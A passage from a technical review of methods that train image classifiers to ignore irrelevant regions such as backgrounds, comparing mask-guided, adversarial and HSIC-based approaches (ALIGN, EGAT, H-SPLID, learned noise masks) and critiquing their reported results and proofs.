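The last result is surprising because the uncovered part of a patch still reveals the label. It may not hold for natural backgrounds, where the uncovered part could contain a different clue. But for R4, these results favour a slightly too small mask over a slightly too large one, and a few accurate masks over many rough ones.

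Masks that fully cover one shortcut can still miss others. The skin-lesion masks, for example, cover the coloured patches but not any other clue that separates the groups. Ghitu and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing a network's reliance on some shortcuts made it rely more heavily on others.

#### Masks from a program

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, tested masks that a segmentation program, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), produced without being told which object mattered. They trained a ResNet-18 so that its Grad-CAM maps matched a mask of the relevant region, and compared four sources of guidance on VLCS, a benchmark of photographs from four collections. The table gives percentage accuracy on new images from the same collection.

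| Guidance | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| SAM masks | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Greyscale copy of the image | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| Masks learned by ALIGN | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

SAM masks lowered accuracy on all four of these collections, although Hong and colleagues write that the masks improve on training without guidance. In one of their examples, SAM outlined the surroundings of some dogs instead of the dogs. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues got close agreement by prompting a similar program with the name of the object, so the prompt may matter more than the quality of the outlines.

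The last row of the table is their own method, ALIGN, which trains a second network, the masker, alongside the classifier. For a mask $M$ that is now 1 on relevant pixels, the masker tries to bring the difference

$$f_y(x\odot M)-f_y(x\odot(1-M))$$

close to 1, where $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label. The classifier should be confident when it sees only the selected pixels, and not when it sees only the others. Further terms keep the mask small and smooth. Training alternates between the two networks, and the classifier learns to match its Grad-CAM maps to the current masks.

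ALIGN's masks depend on what the classifier already uses, so they have the same circularity problem as masks based on saliency maps. Measuring accuracy on photographs from the same source would not reveal this problem.

Hong and colleagues also tested the classifiers on photographs from other sources. On VLCS, ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of 12 combinations of training and test collection. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at four fixed locations, it was the most accurate in only 1 of 12. A good mask should help most on Terra Incognita, because fixed cameras give each location its own backgrounds. The poor result therefore gives little support to learned masks as a replacement for human ones, although it does not prove that the masker selected the wrong pixels.

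### Adding small changes to the object

Masked training does not teach the network to withstand small changes to the object, which combined robustness also requires. The method that Chen and colleagues propose, explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT), combines an attack on the whole image with an explanation penalty:

$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{attack}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{guide}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{mix}}.$$

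The attack term penalises changes in both the output and the Grad-CAM map when PGD alters the image slightly. The guide term penalises differences between the map and a mask of the relevant region. The last term trains the network on blends of two images from the same category and penalises differences between the blended image's map and the blend of the two original images' maps.

EGAT avoids annotation by using a greyscale copy of the image as the mask, so brighter pixels count as more relevant. This is a poor definition of relevance, because in a photo of a black dog in front of a white wall, the wall would count as more relevant than the dog.

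Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on the four VLCS collections and the four Terra Incognita locations. On VOC2007, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack of up to 0.02 per pixel was 12.96% with ordinary training and 45.18% with EGAT. Removing the guide term, which is EGAT's explanation penalty, raised it to 47.59%. Across the eight sets, the guide term lowered accuracy under attack in five, raised it in two and made no difference in one. It improved accuracy on unaltered images in most sets, for example from 74.05% to 78.74% on LabelMe. The robustness therefore comes from the adversarial training, and there is little sign that the guide term adds to it.

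Better masks did help on images from a new source. A network trained on Caltech101 with the greyscale masks scored 46.59% on VOC2007, slightly below an ordinary network's 48.01%. With human-labelled masks, it scored 56.80%. With heavy noise in the greyscale masks, it scored 40.96%, while light noise made almost no difference.

Chen and colleagues did not attack the background separately, so these results do not show that EGAT achieves combined robustness. An attack that allows large changes inside an annotated mask and only small changes elsewhere would match that requirement more closely.

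### Small training sets and masks of the relevant region

With few training images, a gradient penalty may bring no benefit. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, trained 30 networks in each of several settings and found that the penalty rarely beat training on labels alone. They suggest that the penalty and the label loss can pull the parameters in opposite directions. They also point out that marking a region as irrelevant does not show the network which region is relevant.

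Their alternative uses masks of the relevant region and alternates between two stages:

1. Train the whole network on the labels in the usual way.
2. Show the network the image with only the relevant region visible. Adjust one added layer so that the internal features of the full image become more like those of the masked copy.

The second stage leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so the two aims do not compete within a single step.

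Tao and Shokri trained networks on 50 images to tell whether a triangle pointed up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of triangles, which follow the same rule. Average accuracy was 71.3% with labels alone, 59.6% with the gradient penalty and 83.3% with the two-stage method. The two-stage method's advantage can disappear with more data. In a task with foxes and cats, where one class made up 90% of 1,000 training images, all three methods scored between 82% and 84% on a similar test.

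The triangles have no planted shortcut, so the gradient penalty had less to correct than in the decoy tests. Tao and Shokri also argue that when people already know the shortcut, removing it from the training images is simpler than penalising it. Removing a whole background is harder, because whatever replaces it is also a background.

### Choosing a method

For a network with only a few layers, IBP with a gradient penalty and Cert-R4 are reasonable starting points. Cert-R4 needs careful tuning, because its accuracy fell sharply when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers without adjusting the other settings. For networks the size of a ResNet-18, the bounds are usually too loose, and Adv-R4 or masked attacks with a gradient penalty do better in the available results. Attacks make training several times slower. Random noise takes less compute, but is a poor choice when the irrelevant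 region is large and every part of it predicts the label.

If the masks are rough, correcting a small number and using only those is safer than using them all. Pixels that may belong to the object should stay outside the mask. SAM masks need to be checked against the labeled object before they are used in training.

Only IBP and Cert-R4 train the network with upper bounds on the harm that masked changes can do, so an application that needs a guarantee should use one of them. Each new image still needs its own mask and a new computation of the bound. Without a guarantee, anyone deploying the network should at least run a masked attack on held-out images and check accuracy separately for every group that matters, such as patients with cancer.

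## Training without annotated regions

All the methods in the previous section need a mask for at least some of the training images. Other methods use only the images and their labels to infer which features are irrelevant. For example, a feature that varies as much within a category as between categories probably has little bearing on the label. H-SPLID, the training method from the paper with the two-digit test, applies this idea to a network's internal features. A method from 2026 instead learns which areas of each image to keep.

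### How H-SPLID splits the features

In H-SPLID, Miklautz and colleagues treat a network as an encoder followed by one linear layer. The encoder turns an image into a list $z$ of internal features (512 numbers in a ResNet-18), which the linear layer turns into scores. Each feature gets a mask value $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1. Features with a value near 1 are "salient", and the others are "non-salient". This reverses the convention for pixel masks, where 1 means irrelevant. Only the salient part, $\beta\odot z$, reaches the linear layer, so "salient" means that the network uses a feature, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

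Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\lambda_{ce}L_{ce}+\lambda_s\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in C_k}\|\beta\odot(z_i-\mu_k)\|^2+\lambda_n\sum_i\|(1-\beta)\odot(z_i-\mu)\|^2+\rho_s\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_s)+\rho_n\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Z_n).$$

- $L_{ce}$ is the usual classification loss, computed from the salient part alone.
- The $\lambda_s$ term pulls the salient features of each image towards the average $\mu_k$ of its category, where $C_k$ is the set of images in category $k$.
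- The $\lambda_n$ term pulls the non-salient features of all images towards one overall average $\mu$.
- The $\rho_s$ term penalises dependence between the images $X$ and their salient features $Z_s$.
- The $\rho_n$ term penalises dependence between the labels $Y$ and the non-salient features $Z_n$.

The program starts with every feature marked as salient. It trains the network for one pass through the data with the mask fixed, then recalculates the mask with the network fixed, and repeats. Each new mask value blends the old value with the recalculated one, which keeps the mask from changing abruptly. After training, a cut-off at 0.5 classifies each feature as salient or not.

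Miklautz and colleagues say the non-salient features hold the remaining variation, such as the background. But the $\lambda_n$ term is lowest when these features don't vary, so training may erase the background information instead of storing it. In the two-digit test, the non-salient features predicted the left digit with 8.57% accuracy, slightly below chance. This suggests they contain no usable information about the left digit, but it doesn't show that they contain information about the right digit.

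### Measuring dependence with HSIC

The last two terms need a measure of dependence that works for long lists of numbers. Ordinary correlation is not enough, because it detects only straight-line relationships. If $x$ is spread evenly around 0, its correlation with $x^2$ is 0, even though $x$ determines $x^2$.

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues introduced the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005). It combines the covariances between many functions of one variable and many functions of the other. In *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence* (2005), Gretton, Herbrich and colleagues proved that two related measures are zero only when the variables are independent, provided the family of functions is rich enough.

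In practice, HSIC compares pairs of examples. One table, $K_x$, records how similar each pair of images is, and another, $K_z$, records how similar their internal features are. If images that look alike also tend to have similar features, HSIC is large. For $n$ examples, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K_xHK_zH),$$

where $H$ subtracts the row and column averages from the tables. The trace then multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.

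Suppose two of four photographs show sky and two show forest, and a pair has a similarity of 1 if the backgrounds match and 0 if they don't. Subtracting the averages changes these similarities to 0.5 and −0.5. If an internal feature groups the photographs the same way, each of the 16 products of background and feature similarities is 0.25, so HSIC is $4/9\approx0.44$. If the feature instead groups each sky photograph with a forest one, the positive and negative products cancel and HSIC is 0.

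The penalty on the salient features cannot reach zero in a useful classifier, because features that are independent of the image can't identify what it shows. The penalty applies to all information about the image, so training favors keeping information only if it lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty. Information unrelated to the label, such as the right-hand digit, doesn't lower the loss and can be removed. A background that predicts the label does lower the loss, and the penalty doesn't distinguish such a background from the object.

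### One mask value by hand

When the network is fixed, a formula gives the best mask value for each feature:

$$\beta_i=\frac{\lambda_nT_i}{\lambda_sW_i+\lambda_nT_i}.$$

Here $T_i$ is the sum of the squared distances of the feature's values from their overall average, and $W_i$ is the same sum measured from each category's own average. A feature that separates the categories has a small $W_i$ compared with $T_i$, which gives it a high mask value.

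Suppose that a feature has the values 5 and 7 on two photographs of birds and 1 and 3 on two photographs of bears. The overall average is 4, so $T=1+9+9+1=20$. The category averages are 6 and 2, so $W=1+1+1+1=4$. With the weights that Miklautz and colleagues chose for their animal photographs, $\lambda_s=0.1$ and $\lambda_n=0.2$, the mask value is

$$\beta=\frac{0.2\times20}{0.1\times4+0.2\times20}=\frac{4}{4.4}\approx0.91.$$

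A feature with the values 1 and 7 in both categories carries no information about the label. Both sums are 36, and the mask value is $7.2/10.8\approx0.67$, which is lower but still above the cut-off of 0.5.

$W$ never exceeds $T$, so with these weights the formula never gives less than $0.2/0.3$, or two thirds, and every feature should stay salient. Yet Miklautz and colleagues report that only 14 of the 512 features were salient in their best network. The program must therefore do something that the printed formula leaves out. The paper lists a setting called "shared space variation" without explaining it. If the program adds a constant like this to the denominator, a feature that hardly varies gets a value near 0.

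The experiments are consistent with that guess. When Miklautz and colleagues raised $\lambda_n$ from 0.01 to 0.2, the number of salient features fell from 199 to 14, even though the formula alone implies that a larger $\lambda_n$ should raise the mask values. The stronger pull towards the overall average probably flattened most of the features until they no longer counted as salient.

### What the theorem covers

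Miklautz and colleagues also state a theorem about robustness. If $h$ is the network's list of scores and no perturbation $\delta(x)$ has an $\ell_2$ length above $r$, the theorem says that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\|h(x+\delta(x))-h(x)\|_2\le\frac{rRB\sqrt{ks}\,(LR+\|f(0)\|_2)}{\sigma^2K_{\mathcal F}K_{\mathcal G}}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(x,z_s)+o(r).$$

H-SPLID is designed to reduce $s$, the number of salient features, and the HSIC between the input and those features. $L$ limits how fast the encoder $f$ can change, $B$ limits the weights of the last layer, and $k$ is the number of categories. $R$ and $\sigma$ describe the range and spread of the inputs, and the two $K$s depend on how HSIC measures similarity. If nothing else changes, reducing $s$ from 512 to 14 multiplies the main part of the bound by $\sqrt{14/512}\approx0.17$.

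This bound is much weaker than a certified bound for a particular image. It is an average over inputs, so the scores can still change a lot on some of them. The inputs are also idealised, with each pixel drawn independently from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, so they would look like static. The remainder $o(r)$ is negligible only for very small perturbations, so the theorem gives no useful limit when someone replaces a whole background.

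More importantly, the bound limits the effect of a small change equally for all pixels, whether they belong to the bird or the sky, so it can't show that a network ignores the sky. The classifier that separates birds from bears by the brightness of the top strip depends entirely on the background, but it needs only one salient feature, so its $\sqrt{s}$ is as small as a working classifier's can be.

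The printed proof also has a gap: it bounds the average of the network's slopes, then treats this as a bound on their average size, although positive and negative slopes can cancel. For example, on inputs spread evenly around 0, the slopes of $x^2$ average 0, even though the output is sensitive to the input everywhere except at 0. The theorem may still be true, but this proof does not establish it. The case that H-SPLID reduces reliance on backgrounds therefore rests on its experiments.

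### Results on digits and animals

In the two-digit test, H-SPLID reached 97.14% accuracy on unaltered images and 87.46% when PGD attacked the right-hand digit, compared with 96.86% and 31.76% for the standard network. The training data had no annotations marking the right-hand digit as irrelevant. The test suits the method, however, because the digits are paired at random, so the network loses nothing by discarding the one on the right.

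The animal photographs, which show bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras, are harder. They come from COCO, a large collection of photographs with outlined objects. Miklautz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 4,509 images, first with the ordinary loss and then with each method. They used the outlines only to confine the attacks to the background. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack. Group lasso is a penalty that removes whole groups of weights, and HBaR is an earlier method that uses HSIC penalties without splitting the features.

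| Training | Unaltered | Background, 1/255 | Background, 2/255 | Background, 3/255 | Whole image, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.1 | 66.8 | 41.6 | 26.4 | 20.9 |
| Weight decay | 94.3 | 74.1 | 53.4 | 38.7 | 29.3 |
| Group lasso on weights | 92.6 | 71.1 | 52.0 | 38.8 | 29.5 |
| HBaR | 97.1 | 70.1 | 45.4 | 31.4 | 25.2 |
| H-SPLID | 97.9 | 74.2 | 59.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 |

H-SPLID doubled the ordinary network's accuracy at a perturbation size of 3/255 and beat the best alternative by 13.8 points, while losing almost no accuracy on unaltered images. It was no better than weight decay at 1/255.

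H-SPLID improved accuracy over the ordinary network more under whole-image attacks than under background attacks, by 27.9 points compared with 18.0 at 2/255. So the network seems to have become less sensitive to small changes everywhere, including on the animal, which is useful but different from learning to ignore the background. An attack on the animal alone would help separate the two effects, but the paper does not report one.

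Both kinds of penalty improved accuracy. In a separate comparison under PGD, with background changes of up to 3/255, accuracy was 33.75% with the classification loss alone. Adding the two pulls towards averages raised it to 43.69%, adding the two HSIC terms instead raised it to 42.71%, and using all five terms raised it to 57.12%.

The method is sensitive to its settings. With $\lambda_n=0.2$, accuracy under PGD at 3/255 was 57.07%, but with $\lambda_n=0.1$ it was 40.52%. With $\lambda_n=0.5$, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 61.30%, and with $\lambda_n=1$ no salient features remained. Keeping 90% of the old mask value at each update instead of 80% lowered accuracy under attack from 57.92% to 36.68%.

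Miklautz and colleagues chose the settings for every method by accuracy under PGD attacks on whole validation images, so the choice needed no masks. But the ranges they list give 384 combinations for H-SPLID and only six for weight decay, so H-SPLID had many more chances to find a good setting. They also trained each method three times and kept the run that was most robust on the validation images. The error margins in their table come from repeated attacks, so they do not measure variation between training runs.

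No method in the comparison used adversarial training or annotated masks. The results therefore show that H-SPLID beats other penalties that require little computation, but not how it compares with the methods in the previous section. One pass through the COCO photographs took 42.9 seconds with H-SPLID and 37.1 seconds with ordinary training, whereas ten-step PGD training takes several times as long.

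### Accuracy that rises under a stronger attack

The table gives percentage accuracy when PGD attacks a square block of background, a quarter as wide and as high as the image, under three limits on the change per pixel. The attack did less damage to the ordinary network at the largest limit than at a smaller one, and this problem is worse for some of the other networks.

| Training | PGD, 25/255 | PGD, 128/255 | PGD, 255/255 | AutoAttack, 25/255 | AutoAttack, 128/255 | AutoAttack, 255/255 |
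|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 43.9 | 57.2 | 76.9 | 38.5 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| Group lasso on activations | 60.4 | 70.4 | 78.8 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| HBaR | 57.4 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 39.5 | 21.4 | 29.2 |
| H-SPLID | 71.9 | 68.5 | 72.3 | 62.1 | 48.8 | 48.3 |

Under PGD, the weight-decay network's accuracy rises from 43.9% to 76.9% as the attacker gets more freedom, so the search is failing. Under AutoAttack, accuracy falls from 38.5% to 22.5%, which is more believable.

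The failure comes from the short steps, which together can move a value by about 0.16. That is enough to reach the edge of the range from the original value when the limit is 25/255 (about 0.1), but far too little when the limit is 1.0. If the attack starts from a random point in the larger range, the block begins as strong random noise and stays close to it, and these networks apparently handle noise much better than a fitted pattern.

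The error changes the ranking of the methods. At 255/255, weight decay and group lasso score higher than H-SPLID under PGD, but under AutoAttack H-SPLID scores about 19 points higher than any other method in the paper. The PGD figures at the larger limits are therefore unreliable, even for comparing networks. HBaR's rise from 21.4% to 29.2% shows that AutoAttack isn't perfect at this range either.

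This also casts doubt on the 87.46% in the two-digit test, which comes from PGD with a limit of 1.0. The paper gives no other step size for that test and no AutoAttack result. PGD was strong enough to show that the standard network is vulnerable, but its failure to fool H-SPLID is much weaker evidence that H-SPLID is robust. The true worst-case accuracy could be far below 87.46%.

The AutoAttack result at 255/255 is the paper's closest test of invariance to irrelevant features, because the attack can set each pixel in the block to any value. H-SPLID's accuracy fell from 97.9% to 48.3%, although the block covers only one sixteenth of the picture and none of the animal. The network depends on the background less than the others do, but clearly still uses it.

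### Results with natural changes

Three further tests use no attacks. Miklautz and colleagues altered photographs of skin lesions, changing only the skin around the lesion. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy rose from 66.43% with ordinary training to 70.00% with H-SPLID when the brightness was changed, from 63.77% to 68.38% with blur, and from 62.87% to 69.50% with snow-like spots covering parts of the skin. H-SPLID was also 1.33 points more accurate on unaltered images, so part of each gain is unrelated to the changes in the surrounding skin.

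The tests with new backgrounds used a ResNet-50 that was already trained on ImageNet and was then trained further with each method. The ImageNet-9 accuracies are measured over all 368 detailed categories, so they are lower than earlier results that use only nine.

| Test images | Ordinary | Best other method | H-SPLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, original | 74.0 | 75.3 | 76.7 |
| ImageNet-9, background removed | 60.5 | 63.8 | 64.5 |
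| ImageNet-9, random background | 51.2 | 56.4 | 59.5 |
| CounterAnimal, common backgrounds | 78.3 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| CounterAnimal, rare backgrounds | 58.4 | 58.5 | 60.6 |

On ImageNet-9, replacing the background lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 22.8 points and H-SPLID's by 17.2. Some of each drop comes from rough cut-outs of the objects, and there is no result with new backgrounds from the object's own category, which would separate out this effect. But the same cut-outs affected both networks, so H-SPLID probably reduced reliance on the background here.

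There is no such sign on CounterAnimal. H-SPLID was more accurate than the ordinary network by 2.2 points on rare backgrounds and 2.0 points on common ones. The gap between the two groups was therefore almost the same, at 19.7 points for H-SPLID and 19.9 for the ordinary network, so H-SPLID depended on the usual backgrounds about as much. Each result on these two datasets comes from a single training run, so differences of about two points may be chance.

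### Learning which areas to keep

H-SPLID selects internal features, which makes it hard to see what the network has discarded. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, select areas of the image instead. A second network, the mask generator, looks at each image and gives every pixel a value $M$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means keep. Noise $N$ replaces the rest:

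$$x_{\text{masked}}=M\odot x+(1-M)\odot N.$$

The noise has the same average and spread as the image's own pixels, so the filled areas differ less from an ordinary photograph than a black patch would. A ResNet-18 then classifies both the masked image and the full one. The two networks train together on five equally weighted losses. These include a classification loss for each image, a loss that penalizes differences between the classifier's internal features for the two images, and a loss that keeps the mask smooth.

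The fifth loss limits how much of the image the mask keeps. It compares the distribution of mask values with a target in which most values are near 0 or 1 and the average is about 0.29. The generator could reduce a penalty on the total by dimming every pixel equally, without selecting any region. In a sample of ImageNet photographs, the masks kept more than the target, with an average value of about 0.5.

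To test the method, Formby and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto ten scenes, including a beach, a forest and a city. ImageNet-A is the set of photographs that other classifiers tend to get wrong.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | New backgrounds | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 70.22% | 57.23% | 1.98% |
| Trained with masks, given full images | 69.76% | 57.31% | 1.87% |
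| Trained with masks, given masked images | 68.02% | 59.97% | 2.09% |

Training with masks did not make the classifier itself less dependent on backgrounds, since it did no better than the standard network on full images. Only masking the images helped, raising accuracy by 2.7 points, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.2 points. The differences on ImageNet-A are too small to mean much. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, masking lowered accuracy from 75.47% to 67.04%.

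Formby and colleagues argue that their masks explain the answer causally, because the kept areas are enough for the classifier to produce it. This is true in a limited sense. The classifier receives only noise in place of the other areas, but the mask generator receives the whole image. A beach that the mask removes can still change the answer by changing which pixels the generator keeps. The shape of the mask might even reveal the category, as the positions of the selected pixels might have done in Carter and colleagues' experiment. The masked prediction is therefore not proven invariant to the areas that the mask removes.

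What the generator removes also depends almost entirely on the limit on the mask's size. When Formby and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 without the loss that imposes this limit, the generator kept practically the whole image, because training on the labels alone did not penalize keeping the background. With the limit, the generator keeps what best supports the prediction, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. The limit can also fail to have an effect. Many ultrasound scans have large black margins, and removing these was nearly enough to satisfy the limit, so the masks were less selective within the scan.

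### When an object always appears in the same setting

Neither method can separate an object from a setting in which it always appears, as Miklautz and colleagues acknowledge for H-SPLID. If every bird in the training data is in front of sky and every bear in front of forest, a network that recognises the backgrounds classifies every training image the same way as one that recognises the animals, so the labels are not enough to determine which network is right.

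The extra terms in the loss may still favour one of the networks, but not necessarily the better one. The animal feature in the earlier calculation, with values 5 and 7 for birds and 1 and 3 for bears, had a mask value of 0.91. It varies within each category because animals differ in pose and size. A background feature with the value 6 for every bird and 2 for every bear has no such variation, so $W=0$ and its mask value is 1. H-SPLID's formula therefore gives the background feature the higher mask value. The HSIC penalty on the non-salient part doesn't correct this, because it penalises the network for leaving anything there that predicts the label.

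Learned noise masks are similarly biased towards small shortcuts. If every horse photograph has a watermark, the generator can satisfy the size limit by keeping the watermark and replacing the horse with noise, and the classifier would still be right on every training image.

A few exceptions in the data help only a little. If 5% of the birds and bears swap backgrounds, a network that uses only the background is still right 95% of the time. Relying on the animal would lower the classification loss on the exceptions, but they are a small part of the total, and the network may memorise them instead. Collecting more photographs in the same proportions does not make the exceptions more common.

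Photographs from other settings, edited backgrounds and annotated masks can all teach a classifier to ignore the setting, but someone must first decide that the setting should not matter. That decision depends on the label, since water is relevant to identifying a lakeshore but not an otter.
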